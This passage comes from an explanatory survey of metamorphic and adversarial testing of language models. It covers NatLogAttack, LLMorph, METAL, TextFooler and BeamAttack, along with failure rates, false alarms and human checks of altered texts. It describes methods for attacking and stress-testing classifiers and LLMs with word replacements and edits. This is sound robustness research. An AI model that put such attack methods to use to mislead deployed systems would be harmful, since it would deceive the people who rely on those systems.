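- **Question similarity.** A question with an added detail should no longer mean the same as the shorter one. "How can I delete my Instagram account?" is different from the same question with "if I don't know my own password or email" at the end.

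Each rule has exceptions. Replacing "to date" with "to appointment" makes a sentence meaningless. Adding "good" to "This is not a film" gives "This is not a good film", which is more negative even though "good" is a positive word. A question about a "CPL" means the same after a writer adds "(commercial pilot program)" in brackets.

Graduate students of English checked the reported errors, but only samples of them for sentiment analysis and question similarity. They judged 97.3% of the reports in reading comprehension to be real errors, 97.5% in sentiment analysis and 92.7% in question similarity. The most common reason for rejecting a reading comprehension report was that the correct answer had changed.

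However, there were far fewer separate problems than violations. The two reading comprehension models broke the rule 69,800 times. Ji and colleagues removed violations that repeated the same question and wrong answer, and errors that the models had already made on the original paragraphs. Fewer than 1,800 violations remained.

### When "dog" can become "animal"

Natural language inference depends on exact logical relations, so replacing a word with a related one is especially risky. In *NatLogAttack*, Zheng and Zhu (2023) tested several general attack methods on the premise "Betty lives in Berlin" and the hypothesis "Betty lives in Germany". One method changed "lives" to "dies" in the hypothesis, and another changed "Berlin" to "Prague" in the premise. The premise no longer entails the hypothesis in either altered pair.

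Zheng and Zhu instead chose replacements using natural logic, a set of rules for working out what follows from a sentence directly from its wording. Every dog is an animal, but whether "dog" can become "animal" depends on where it stands:

| Sentence | After the replacement | Does the second follow from the first? |
|---|---|---|
| A dog barked. | An animal barked. | Yes |
| An animal barked. | A dog barked. | No |
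| No dog barked. | No animal barked. | No |
| No animal barked. | No dog barked. | Yes |

Replacing a word with a more general one keeps a true sentence true if the word is in an "upward" position, such as after "a". In a "downward" position, such as after "no", the replacement has to be more specific. "All the kids run" contains both positions. It implies that all the boys run, because "kids" is in a downward position, and that all the kids move, because "run" is in an upward one.

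NatLogAttack uses a parser to find the direction of each position and WordNet to find more general or more specific words. It can also add or remove adjectives, adverbs and phrases, since a brown dog is a kind of dog. A language model ranks the new hypotheses by fluency. NatLogAttack tries them on the target model until one causes an error, and stops after 500 attempts if none does.

The new label depends on how the original hypothesis H relates to the new one, H*. These examples show four of the rules:

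| Premise | H | H* | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog is asleep. | An animal is asleep. | A living thing is asleep. | stays entailment |
| No animal is asleep. | An animal is asleep. | A dog is asleep. | stays contradiction |
| A dog is asleep. | An animal is asleep. | No animal is asleep. | entailment becomes contradiction |
| No animal is asleep. | An animal is asleep. | It is false that an animal is asleep. | contradiction becomes entailment |

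All four are logically sound. In the second row, for example, H* can be true only if H is true. The premise rules out H, so it also rules out H*.

Zheng and Zhu also use two rules that can fail. The first keeps the label "neutral" when H* is more specific than H. It fails for the premise "There is no dog in the yard", which is neutral towards "There is an animal in the yard" (H) but contradicts "There is a dog in the yard" (H*). The second rule changes "entailment" to "neutral" when H* is more specific than H. It fails when the premise is as specific as H*. For example, the premise "A dog is asleep" entails both "An animal is asleep" (H) and "A dog is asleep" (H*), so the label should stay "entailment".

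At least three annotators checked each altered pair, and an attack counted as a success only if the model was wrong and most annotators agreed with the intended label. The reported success rates therefore don't depend on these rules being right. With rules that keep the label, NatLogAttack succeeded in 36% to 57% of cases across two models and four datasets. It beat the best of five other methods by 8 to 14 percentage points on two datasets, but by at most 2.3 points on the two general-purpose datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI.

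Rules that change the label needed far fewer attempts. When a rule was meant to change the label from entailment to neutral, attacks on RoBERTa succeeded in 51% to 57% of cases, after fewer than five attempts on average. In all six examples that Zheng and Zhu print, the model kept its old answer. Tests that only check whether the answer stays the same would miss this kind of error.

A sentence can follow logically from another and still sound unnatural. For example, NatLogAttack added "on trampoline" to a statement that someone can't speak German confidently at all.

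### Relations over several texts

Manino, Rozanova and colleagues pointed out in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (2022) that most rules for text start from a single source input, and they proposed rules that start from two or three.

One of these rules compares two film reviews. If a model scores the first as more positive than the second, it should still do so after a program adds the same sentence to both. The tester doesn't need to know whether the added sentence is positive or negative.

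With k texts, a rule for single texts gives k tests, a rule for ordered pairs gives k², and a rule for ordered triples gives k³. Manino and colleagues used 10,605 reviews, which form more than 112 million ordered pairs. The model has to score each review only twice, once with the added sentence and once without, so 21,210 runs are enough for all these comparisons.

These tests are not independent, because one review with an unstable score can cause violations in thousands of pairs. The review "This isn't a 'Friday' worth waiting for", which the model misclassified as positive, appeared in the most violations. The model also misclassified other reviews, but these caused no violations because it ranked them consistently.

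The share of pairs that broke the rule ranged from 4.5% when the program added "Here is my review:" to 10.0% when it added "My friends were happy, though." The rule is plausible but doesn't follow logically, because an added sentence need not affect both reviews equally. For example, "though" contrasts with a bad review but fits a good one less well. The test also counts any reversal of order as a violation, even between two reviews with almost the same score.

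Transitivity is a relation over three inputs. If a poodle is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal, then a poodle is a kind of animal. Manino and colleagues tested a model that predicts such relations between words in four languages. They sampled triples of words and kept those for which the model accepted the first two links. The model rejected the third link in 61% to 74% of these cases, so at least one of its three answers must be wrong in each of them.

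For synonyms, the model rejected the third link in 61% to 81% of cases. This result is harder to interpret because a violation can occur even when all three answers are correct. For example, "difficult" is a synonym of "hard", and "hard" is a synonym of "solid", but "difficult" does not mean "solid".

CheckList's tests on Quora questions include similar rules. If question A is a duplicate of B and of C, then B and C should be duplicates of each other. BERT broke this rule in 9.7% of tests and RoBERTa in 8.5%. Reversing the order of the two questions in a pair changed 4.4% of BERT's answers and 2.2% of RoBERTa's.

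Manino and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal signals of a natural language inference model to predict whether one word was more general than another. They then checked whether the classifier's output predicted the model's answers as natural logic requires. The prediction failed in 40.6% of about 9 million tests, compared with about 50% expected by chance. In downward positions, such as "There was no ⟨x⟩", it failed in 51.9% of tests. These violations suggest that the model doesn't reach its answers by combining word meanings with positions. But they don't prove that any answer was wrong, because a model can reach a correct answer in another way.

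### Firmer answers for fewer texts

A tester can apply a synonym or paraphrase rule to almost any text, but the rule may change the correct answer. Logical rules predict the new answer more reliably but need more specific inputs. Natural logic needs a sentence that the parser can analyse and a word that has a suitable related term in the dictionary. Zheng and Zhu acknowledge that it also can't express some common forms of argument. For example, it can't combine "If it rains, the match is off" and "It is raining" to conclude that the match is off.

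The expected answer can be firm but easy to satisfy. One rule that Cho and colleagues tested starts with a text that entails two others and requires only that those two do not contradict each other, so both "entailment" and "neutral" pass. This rule and three similar ones found very few errors, with failure rates of 0% to 2%, compared with 19% for synonyms. The comparison is rough because the synonym tests covered four tasks and the logical ones covered only natural language inference.

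Even a sound logical rule depends on correct facts about words. WordNet can supply the fact that a dog is an animal, but a program also has to recognise whether "dog" means the animal in a given sentence, because "She ate a hot dog" does not entail "She ate a hot animal."

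## Running the rules on hundreds of thousands of texts

Most of the experiments described so far tried a few rules on one or two tasks, and each had its own way of marking answers. To compare rules, a tester has to run many of them on the same models and check the answers in the same way. Cho and colleagues wrote a program called LLMorph to do this, and it produced the roughly half a million tests mentioned earlier.

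### One test from start to finish

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, describe how the program works. The user supplies the name of a model, a list of unlabelled texts, a prompt for each task and the rules to apply. In one example, they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a question about glaciers:

1. The source input was the statement "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", followed by a question about which geological features glaciers form.
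2. The rule was that extra spaces should not change the answer, so the program added some at random to produce the follow-up input.
3. The program put both versions into the same prompt. This told the model to use only the information provided, to answer in a short sentence and to write "unknown" if it could not answer.
4. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to the source input and "cirque" to the follow-up input.
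5. The program compared the answers, found that they differed and recorded a violation.

At the end of a run, the user gets a file with both inputs, both answers and the result of every test.

"Unknown" is the better answer because the text says only that glaciers form in cirques, and the prompt rules out outside knowledge. Cho and colleagues also consider "unknown" correct, but their reason is that glaciers don't form cirques. This is mistaken, since glaciers carve cirques out of the rock.

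In LLMorph, ordinary code carries out 15 of the 36 rules, such as adding a random sentence or imitating typing mistakes. The other 21, such as paraphrasing, need a language model prompted with a few worked examples. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2, an open model, because usage limits made GPT-4 impractical. They also tested Hermes 2 itself, and they acknowledge that this could have biased the results.

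Some rules have conditions, and the program discards any test that does not meet them. If an input has two parts, the program changes each part separately and then both together where it can. One premise-hypothesis pair can therefore give three follow-up inputs under a single rule.

### Deciding whether two answers match

For natural language inference, the program only has to check whether two answers are identical. Sentiment scores are numbers, and LLMorph treats two scores as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1.

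Free-form answers are harder to compare because the same answer can have many wordings. LLMorph uses a small language model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two embeddings u and v:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The similarity score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. By default, LLMorph counts two answers as equivalent if they score above 0.8 and as different if they score below 0.4. A pair that scores 0.6 counts as neither, so it breaks both a rule that requires the same answer and a rule that requires a different one.

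Cho and colleagues examined a preliminary set of answers by hand and chose these thresholds, which caught 75% of the genuine violations in that set and missed the rest.

Comparing answers by similarity also raises false alarms, because the similarity score "effectively becomes part of the oracle," as Terragni puts it. "Unknown" and a sentence explaining that the text doesn't give the answer mean the same, but their embeddings may not be similar enough to count as a match. Failures to recognise such answers as equivalent caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering. A question can also have several correct answers. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that switches from one answer to the other after the change has not made a mistake.

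### A catalogue of 191 rules

To find rules for LLMorph, Cho and colleagues searched for papers from 1998 to June 2024 and got 1,024 results. They kept 44 that tested a language system and stated the rules they used, leaving out papers concerned only with bias. These papers contained 191 distinct rules for 24 tasks. Under most of the rules, the answer should stay the same, and under the next largest group, it should change. Other researchers can add to Cho, Ruberto and Terragni's online *Metamorphic Relations Catalog For Testing NLP Systems*.

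Sentiment analysis has the most rules, with 32, but 20 of them come from a single paper. The 24 rules for translation come from 14 studies. Many of the catalogue's 191 rules also overlap, so it is less varied than its size suggests. For example, it has separate rules for replacing any word with a synonym, replacing only nouns, and replacing only words in a premise.

For their experiment, Cho and colleagues chose 36 rules that were common, suited to several tasks or easy to understand. They applied them to four tasks:

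- answering questions about a passage
- natural language inference
- scoring sentiment
- relation extraction, which means naming the relation between two people or things in a text

They tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Hermes 2. For each of 108 pairings of a rule with a task, they sampled 1,000 inputs from an existing dataset. The paper reports 561,267 tests in total, although its results tables add up to 549,548.

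### Failure rates, and a rule that changes nothing

On average, the models broke the rules in 18% of tests. GPT-4 had the lowest failure rate (14%), followed by Llama 3.1 (18%) and Hermes 2 (21%). The rate varied more by task, from 12% for question answering and 19% for natural language inference to 25% for sentiment and 32% for relation extraction.

The table shows some of the insertions, reorderings and swaps from earlier sections, with their catalogue numbers. It also includes a rule under which the program resends the text unchanged.

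| Rule | Number | Tests | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 49 | 11,206 | 10% |
| Add a random sentence at the end | 84 | 14,217 | 11% |
| Shuffle the sentences | 19 | 5,178 | 14% |
| Switch between active and passive | 136 | 20,243 | 15% |
| Swap two names in a symmetric relation | 141 | 2,165 | 6% |
| Swap two names in an asymmetric relation and expect the opposite relation | 142 | 2,165 | 80% |

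The 10% failure rate for unchanged text can only come from randomness in the model or mistakes in comparing the answers, so it is important for interpreting all the other rates. According to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), details of the hardware and software can make a model's answers vary even when it is set to always choose the most probable next word.

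Changing nothing gave a failure rate of 10%. Changing the capitalisation, the tense or the number of nouns gave the same rate, and adding a random sentence raised it by one percentage point. So a violation under one of these rules is weak evidence that the change itself confused the model.

Subtracting 10 points from every rate would be too simple, however, because the rules covered different mixtures of tasks. Relation extraction, which had the highest failure rate, made up about 42% of the shuffling tests but only 19% of the tests without a change. This alone could explain why shuffling appears to do more harm. A fairer comparison would send each source text twice unchanged and once altered, then compare the two failure rates.

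The rate for added sentences may also include false alarms, because adding a sentence to a hypothesis can change the correct label, as Naik and colleagues pointed out.

The results for the two name swaps are difficult to interpret, although the rules themselves are reasonable. If Ana employs Ben, swapping the names should reverse the direction of employment, while two business partners remain partners in either order. No relation can be both symmetric and asymmetric, yet both rules have exactly 2,165 tests, as does another rule used only for relation extraction. This suggests that the program did not sort the texts by type of relation before counting the tests. The paper's comparison with labels also implies failure rates of 49% and 95% for these two rules, instead of 6% and 80%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

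Apart from the asymmetric swap, the highest failure rate was 39%, for a rule that removes keywords, which should change the model's answer. Replacing words with their opposites and adding a negation each had a failure rate of 27%. In these tests, a failure means that the model's answer changed too little.

### What labels catch and rules miss

Cho and colleagues also compared the answers to the source texts with the human labels in the datasets, which sorts the tests into four groups:

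| | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule held | about 53% | about 27% |
| Rule broken | about 11% | about 10% |

The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding, and the two groups with violations total 21%, not 18%. This seems to be because the percentages are means of three averages, taken over rules, tasks and models, so a rule with 2,165 tests counts as much as one with 24,000. Averaging over the three models, which ran similar numbers of tests, gives 56%, 25%, 11% and 8%. By that measure, the rules caught about a quarter of the wrong source answers. In question answering, they caught only about one in eight.

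Relation extraction distorts the comparison. About 87% of the models' source answers on this task did not match the labels, far more than on any other task. Each text can support several relations, but the program accepted only one, chosen at random from those in the dataset, so many of the answers counted as wrong were probably correct.

In 11% of tests, the source answer was correct but the model's answers broke the rule. Cho and colleagues describe these cases as faults that testing with labels misses. This is true if the tester uses labels only for the source texts. But if a rule preserves labels, the tester can also apply each label to the follow-up text, which would expose the same errors. The follow-up texts reveal these errors, and the rule's advantage is that it can detect them without labels.

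Not all of these violations were errors, either. When Cho and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they judged 62% to be genuine.

### Running the failures ten times

Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine times with the same texts to see how much randomness affected the results. Including the original run, 28% failed all ten times, 62% failed at least six times, and 8% failed only in the original run. On average, a violation recurred in about 61% of the additional runs.

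Cho and colleagues concluded that randomness was not a major concern. Most violations were not one-off accidents, but 38% of them occurred in half of the runs or fewer. Running each test once will therefore give a somewhat different list of failures each time. They also did not repeat the tests that had passed, so we don't know how many would have failed on another run.

Repeating a test does not separate genuine errors from false alarms. Among the violations that people had checked, 21% of the genuine errors and 23% of the false alarms recurred in all ten runs. Of the false alarms caused by a faulty transformation, 46% did. This makes sense, because if a transformation changes the correct answer, a good model should change its answer in every run.

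### The earlier framework, METAL

LLMorph builds on Hyun, Guo and Babar's *METAL* (2023), which combined 13 kinds of change to a text with five templates for the expected result. The combinations gave 273 relations for six tasks, including summarisation and detecting toxic language, so this number is not directly comparable to LLMorph's 36 rules. LLMorph includes the relevant changes from METAL and adds others, such as rules based on logic.

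Hyun and colleagues tested Google's PaLM, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. They measured how often a change to the input altered the model's output and weighted the result by text quality, so their score can't be compared directly with LLMorph's failure rates. They did not check by hand how many violations were false alarms.

Cho and colleagues say LLMorph lets users choose which rules to run and makes it easier to add tasks, whereas METAL is a single notebook of code. They also say they ran orders of magnitude more tests, but METAL used about 42,000 requests per model and LLMorph ran about 183,000 tests per model, so the difference is probably closer to a factor of ten.

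### The cost of a large run

LLMorph calls a model two or three times for each source input: once to answer the source text, once to answer the follow-up text, and sometimes once to write the follow-up text. A tester can save calls by storing the source answer and reusing it for every rule. The experiment also saved calls by using the same follow-up texts for all three models. Based on the number of tests, the experiment probably took between 650,000 and 1.2 million calls, depending on whether the program reused the source answers.

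Repeating the 99,099 failed tests nine more times added 891,891 tests, more than the original experiment had. METAL's 42,000 requests used about 19 million tokens per model, or about 450 per request. At that length, a million requests would use roughly 450 million tokens.

Teams that test their own software can start much smaller. Terragni recommends running five to ten rules specific to the system whenever the model or the prompt changes. A rise in the failure rate signals a possible problem. This is a good use for imperfect rules, because false alarms that occur at a steady rate affect the change in the failure rate less than the failure rate itself.

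The cost also depends on whether the tester samples follow-up texts without regard to their effect, as LLMorph does, or searches for harmful ones, which takes several attempts on each text. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of causing a violation, the chance of at least one violation in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.11, the rate for added sentences, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on about 69% of texts. The real figure would be lower because attempts on the same text are not independent, but a more selective search could raise it. False alarms accumulate in the same way. If 2% of changes caused a false alarm, ten attempts would produce at least one on about 18% of texts.

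A search needs different measures from a random test. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) reports the share of altered texts that change the model's prediction, how many of those also pass a check on their meaning, and how long it took to find the first of these.

### Failure rates for newer models

LLMorph can test any model available through OpenAI's API, and switching models only requires changing a name in its settings, but nobody appears to have published results for its 36 rules on models released in 2026. The three models in the original experiment are now old, so their failure rates may not apply to current ones. Those rates may even have been too low at the time. Cho and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes answered badly garbled texts suspiciously well, perhaps because they had been trained on the datasets.

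The closest recent figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who tested each of six models on 3,091 groups of related logic problems. Across their 20 rules, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's answers broke the rules in 20.8% of the groups, the lowest rate of the six. The rate was 26.8% for GPT-5.2 and 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner, which was the highest.

These rates are higher than the 14% that Cho and colleagues found for GPT-4, but the source texts and rules were different, and both have a large effect, so the comparison does not show that newer models are less consistent. The logical rules in LLMorph, for example, produced very few violations on short, simple sentences, even though the models were older. Measuring progress would require running old and new models on the same texts, with the same rules and the same method of comparing answers.

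## How often the correct answer changes after all

A failure rate counts every violation, whether the model made a mistake or the rule changed the correct answer. To tell these apart, somebody has to read the altered texts and decide the correct answers. Researchers who did this for a sample of texts found faults in 1% to 93% of them. The range is wide partly because the rules differ in quality and partly because the researchers sampled differently. Some sampled from all the texts a rule had produced, and others only from those on which a model's answer had changed.

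### Invalid texts and false alarms

A rule's invalid rate, v, is the share of all its follow-up texts whose correct answer changed although the rule says it should not. The false alarm share is the share of violations that are not model errors. It is usually larger than v because a good model changes its answer when the correct answer changes, so invalid texts are more common among violations than among all follow-up texts.

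Suppose a model answers every source text correctly. It then changes its answer on a share a of the invalid follow-up texts and errs on a share b of the valid ones. Out of all tests, va are false alarms and (1 − v)b are genuine errors, so

false alarm share = va / (va + (1 − v)b)

The table gives the result for a = 80%.

| Invalid rate (v) | Model errs on 20% of valid texts | Model errs on 5% | Model errs on 1% |
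|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 45% |
| 5% | 17% | 46% | 81% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |

When a rule changes the correct answer in 5% of texts, nearly half of the violations are false alarms if the model errs on 5% of the valid texts, and about four in five are false alarms if it errs on 1%. The same rule therefore becomes less trustworthy as models improve.

To keep false alarms below 10% for the model that errs on 1% of valid texts, the invalid rate would have to be below 0.14%, or about one text in 700. Reading 100 random texts and finding none invalid isn't enough to confirm this, because the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To be reasonably sure the rate is below 0.14%, a tester would have to read more than 2,000 texts and find none invalid.

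One experiment allows an estimate of both quantities for the same texts. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people replaced words to mislead a sentiment classifier while trying to keep the sentiment the same. They misled it with 49% of the texts. Other people judged that the sentiment was unchanged in 58% of the texts that misled the classifier and in 90% of those that did not. So about 26% of all the texts were invalid, compared with 42% of the apparent successes. The classifier had changed its answer on about 80% of the invalid texts, which is the value of a in the table. The difficulty therefore affects changes made by people as well as automatic methods.

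### Checks of all the texts a rule produced

The lowest invalid rates come from tightly constrained edits. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of another model's solution. They used a program to edit maths solutions in three ways that should not affect whether a solution is correct. Three graduate researchers then judged 500 edited solutions without knowing which edit the program had made.

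| Edit | Final answer changed | Reasoning no longer valid |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a phrase such as "clearly" | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Adding steps that repeat or verify earlier ones | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Reordering the steps | 5.9% | 11.3% |

When reordering steps, the program was supposed to keep each one after the steps it depends on. Most of the invalid solutions arose because it got these dependencies wrong.

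Shihab and colleagues use the right-hand column as the invalid rate. This makes sense for models that judge individual steps, but a tester who needed only the final answer to stay the same could use the lower figures. They removed the solutions that annotators rejected, but the annotators checked only 500. Most of the 4,687 solutions in the main experiment were therefore unread, and some of those are probably invalid too.

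Looser edits fail much more often. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program to rewrite prompts to resemble English written by native speakers of eight other languages. The program dropped articles, changed the word order and chose different words. Two members of the team compared each of 360 rewritten prompts with its original, and a third settled disagreements. A prompt passed if it kept its meaning and the information needed for the task. Depending on the language, 60.0% to 73.3% passed. In a separate check of prompts with typing errors, 88.3% passed at the mildest level and 63.3% at the most severe.

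In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 96.8% of the original problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, and an average of 77.2% after the eight kinds of rewriting. Damaged prompts could explain this entire drop of about 20 points, because the share of prompts that had lost essential content was larger than the drop.

But a prompt could fail the check and still have the same correct answer. At the most severe level of typing errors, 37% of the sampled prompts failed, yet GPT-5.2 still solved 91.0% of the maths problems. The errors may have damaged maths problems less than other prompts, or the model may have recovered information that the raters considered lost.

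Liu and colleagues also checked prompts that had been both rewritten and given typing errors, and 70.8% to 91.7% of these passed. Typing errors are unlikely to have made the rewritten prompts clearer, so the higher pass rate is probably due to the small sample, which came from only 12 original prompts, compared with 45 in the other checks.

### Word-replacement attacks

Attacks that replace words are among the most likely to change the correct answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two leading methods of the time, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

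Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the original text's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Texts altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28 and those altered by GeneticAttack averaged 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. Earlier studies had often asked how similar the original and altered texts were. Morris and colleagues considered this misleading, because texts that differ in only a few words can seem similar even when those words reverse the meaning.

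They then added a grammar checker to TextFooler and required the new words and sentences to be more similar to the originals, tightening the limits until people on average agreed or nearly agreed that the meaning was preserved. On one set of film reviews, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9%, and it fell even further on four other datasets. Some of the lost successes were genuine, though, because stricter limits also reject some valid replacements.

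In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods to five language tasks. At least four of five annotators agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the resulting texts. The other 90% includes texts that only divided the annotators, so 90% is not the share of texts whose correct answer changed.

The selection of texts also made the result worse. The researchers kept only texts that seemed to mislead all three models used to develop the attacks. A text whose correct answer has changed is especially likely to pass this test, because all three models may give the new correct answer and be marked wrong.

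The texts that passed the human check still caused many errors. ELECTRA, a strong model at the time, averaged 93.16 on the ordinary tasks and 41.69 on the new benchmark. The attacks had therefore exposed real weaknesses, but people had to pick out the valid texts from a much larger number of unusable ones.

A more recent attack, which replaces or deletes words, did even worse at preserving meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of over 99% for it. On fact-checking claims aimed at a model trained to resist attacks, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning averaged 0.84 out of 1. But human judges found that only 7% of a sample consisting almost entirely of such claims preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense.

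*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition that the judgements come from. At least two annotators judged each pair of texts, with a third if they disagreed, according to the *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*. The 7% was the lowest score in the human evaluation, so it should not be taken as typical. It also measures meaning rather than labels, and a false claim can still be false after its meaning changes.

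Fazla and colleagues suggest two causes. The program took its replacements from a language model that predicts which words fit a gap, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. In "The film was a success", for example, "failure" would also fit. Deleting words probably produced many of the nonsensical texts.

### The AEON user study

Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, used four word-level methods to generate 8,000 texts from five datasets. The models they tested gave an unexpected answer to 3,262 of these. The researchers then picked 500 of those at random, 100 from each dataset. For each one, three people chose the label they thought was correct and rated how natural the text was and whether it meant the same as the original.

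For 44% of the texts, the label most participants chose differed from the original, and Huang and colleagues counted these as false alarms. They classed 71% of the texts as inconsistent with the original meaning and 57% as unnatural. Only 15% had neither fault. At least 27% of the texts (71% minus 44%) changed their meaning but kept their label.

The paper sometimes confuses the two quantities. Its abstract gives 44% as a share of all generated texts, although people judged only the reported errors. It also states that only 1,435 of the 8,000 texts triggered software errors. But 1,435 is 44% of the 3,262 reported errors, so it is the estimated number of false alarms, and about 1,827 errors would be genuine. The estimated false alarms alone make up 18% of the 8,000 texts. The invalid rate was probably higher, because the models may have kept their old answers on other invalid texts.

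Some of the labels are disputable. In one natural language inference example that the paper presents as a good test, the premise describes a man under a running shower with shampoo in his hair. The program changed the hypothesis from "A man is taking a shower" to "A man is taking a bath". Many readers would say that the premise does not entail the new hypothesis.

The study also has no comparison figure for unaltered texts, on which people sometimes disagree with the official label too. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) provides one for sentiment. Its 378 participants chose the official label for 88.78% of original texts and 71.86% of texts altered by nine word-level attacks. At first sight, this suggests that about 28% of the altered texts had changed their label. But if people also disagree with the correct label of an altered text about 11% of the time, then

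(1 − v) × 0.888 + v × 0.112 = 0.719

which gives v ≈ 22%. The same correction would reduce AEON's 44% by only about two points. The attacks also differed from one another. For four of the nine, people chose the official label more than 80% of the time, which was not significantly different from the original texts.

### LLMorph's manual check

Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand, from a much wider range of rules, and judged 62% to be genuine. They took three violations from almost every combination of model, task and rule, so a rule with only a few violations has as much weight in the sample as one with thousands. This is useful for comparing rules, but the 62% may not apply to all of the 99,099 violations in the experiment. The three authors divided the checking among themselves, and each violation seems to have had only one judge, so we don't know how often a second would have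 agreed.

The other 38% were not all cases in which the correct answer had changed:

- **Faulty transformations.** This was the most common cause. Some changed the text too much, while others changed it too little under a rule that expected a different answer.
- **Faulty comparisons.** These mainly affected question answering and relation extraction. In 24% of the false alarms in relation extraction, the model had given two different but correct answers.
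- **Unsuitable rules.** In only one case did the rule itself make no sense for the text.

Cho and colleagues also collected the lowest and highest false alarm rates from 15 earlier studies of metamorphic testing for language:

| Task | Studies | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8 | 0% | 57% |
| Question answering | 4 | 0% | 38% |
| Finding names in a text | 1 | 2% | 20% |
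| Finding words that refer to the same thing | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Various tasks | 1 | 2% | 8% |

They describe their results as comparable to these, but their average of 38% is higher than the highest rate in 11 of the 15 studies. One possible reason is that they tried many rules on tasks for which nobody had proposed them.

### What separates good rules from bad ones

Adding a word like "clearly" to a solution leaves its content intact, but replacing a noun or adjective can easily change the correct answer. Attacks such as TextFooler increase this risk by replacing the words that most influence the classifier's answer. In a film review, these are likely to be words such as "riveting" or "frustrating", on which the correct label also depends. In one review from the AEON study, an attack changed "a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork".

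The safer rules also have conditions that a program can check. For example, NLPLego's rule for reading comprehension does not change any phrase related to the question or answer, and it produced few false alarms. Such a condition is reliable only if the program checks it correctly, as the reordered solutions showed.

A rule's safety also depends on the task. However, Cho and colleagues found that some rules, including inserting words and changing capital letters, produced a high share of genuine violations on several tasks.

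In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues took replacement rules that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's method had found for a sentiment classifier and applied them to factual claims. Only 50% of the altered claims were grammatical, had the right label and met the requirements of the task. The rules often changed "a" to "the" or deleted "only", which rarely affects the sentiment of a review but can make a true claim false.

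### Scoring attacks by correctness

Thorne and colleagues wanted to compare attacks without rewarding them for producing incorrect texts. Their test used FEVER, a fact-checking task in which a system must usually find the evidence in Wikipedia as well as label the claim. They ran each attack against six systems and annotated about 100 of its claims without knowing which attack had produced them. They then calculated the attack's "potency":

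potency = c × (average over all systems of 1 − score)

Here c is the share of correct claims, and the score, from 0 to 1, is a system's result on the altered claims. The second factor alone is called the "raw potency".

| Method | Raw potency | Correct claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| No change | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| Automatic rules found on FEVER | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
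| Automatic rules found on a sample of FEVER | 53.9% | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Automatic rules found on sentiment data | 47.4% | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Automatic paraphrases | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |

Automatic paraphrases had the highest raw potency but came last after the correction. Apart from the handwritten rules, every attack scored lower than leaving the claims unchanged. The systems made many errors on ordinary claims, and nearly all of those claims were correct.

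The handwritten rules also produced some errors. One of them changes "X is a Y" to "There is a Y called X". It works for most claims, but it turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer".

Multiplying by c is only a rough correction, because it assumes that systems fail equally often on correct and incorrect claims. They are likely to fail more often on claims with the wrong label, since a right answer then counts as an error. For the paraphrases, 66% of the claims were incorrect and the raw potency was 65.6%, so almost all the failures could have been on incorrect claims. If the systems failed on 80% of the incorrect claims, their failures on correct claims would make up about 13% of all tests, rather than the 22% that multiplying by c gives. For the handwritten rules, the same assumption gives 55%, close to the reported 56.5%.

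Thorne and colleagues also defined the "resilience" of a system as its average score across the attacks, with more weight on attacks that produce more correct claims:

resilience = Σ(c × score) / Σc

The most resilient system ranked only fourth on ordinary claims. It was resilient partly because it often answered that there was not enough information, the only label that doesn't require supporting evidence.

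Uncorrected success rates can also make one attack look better than another because it has looser limits. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under strict ones.

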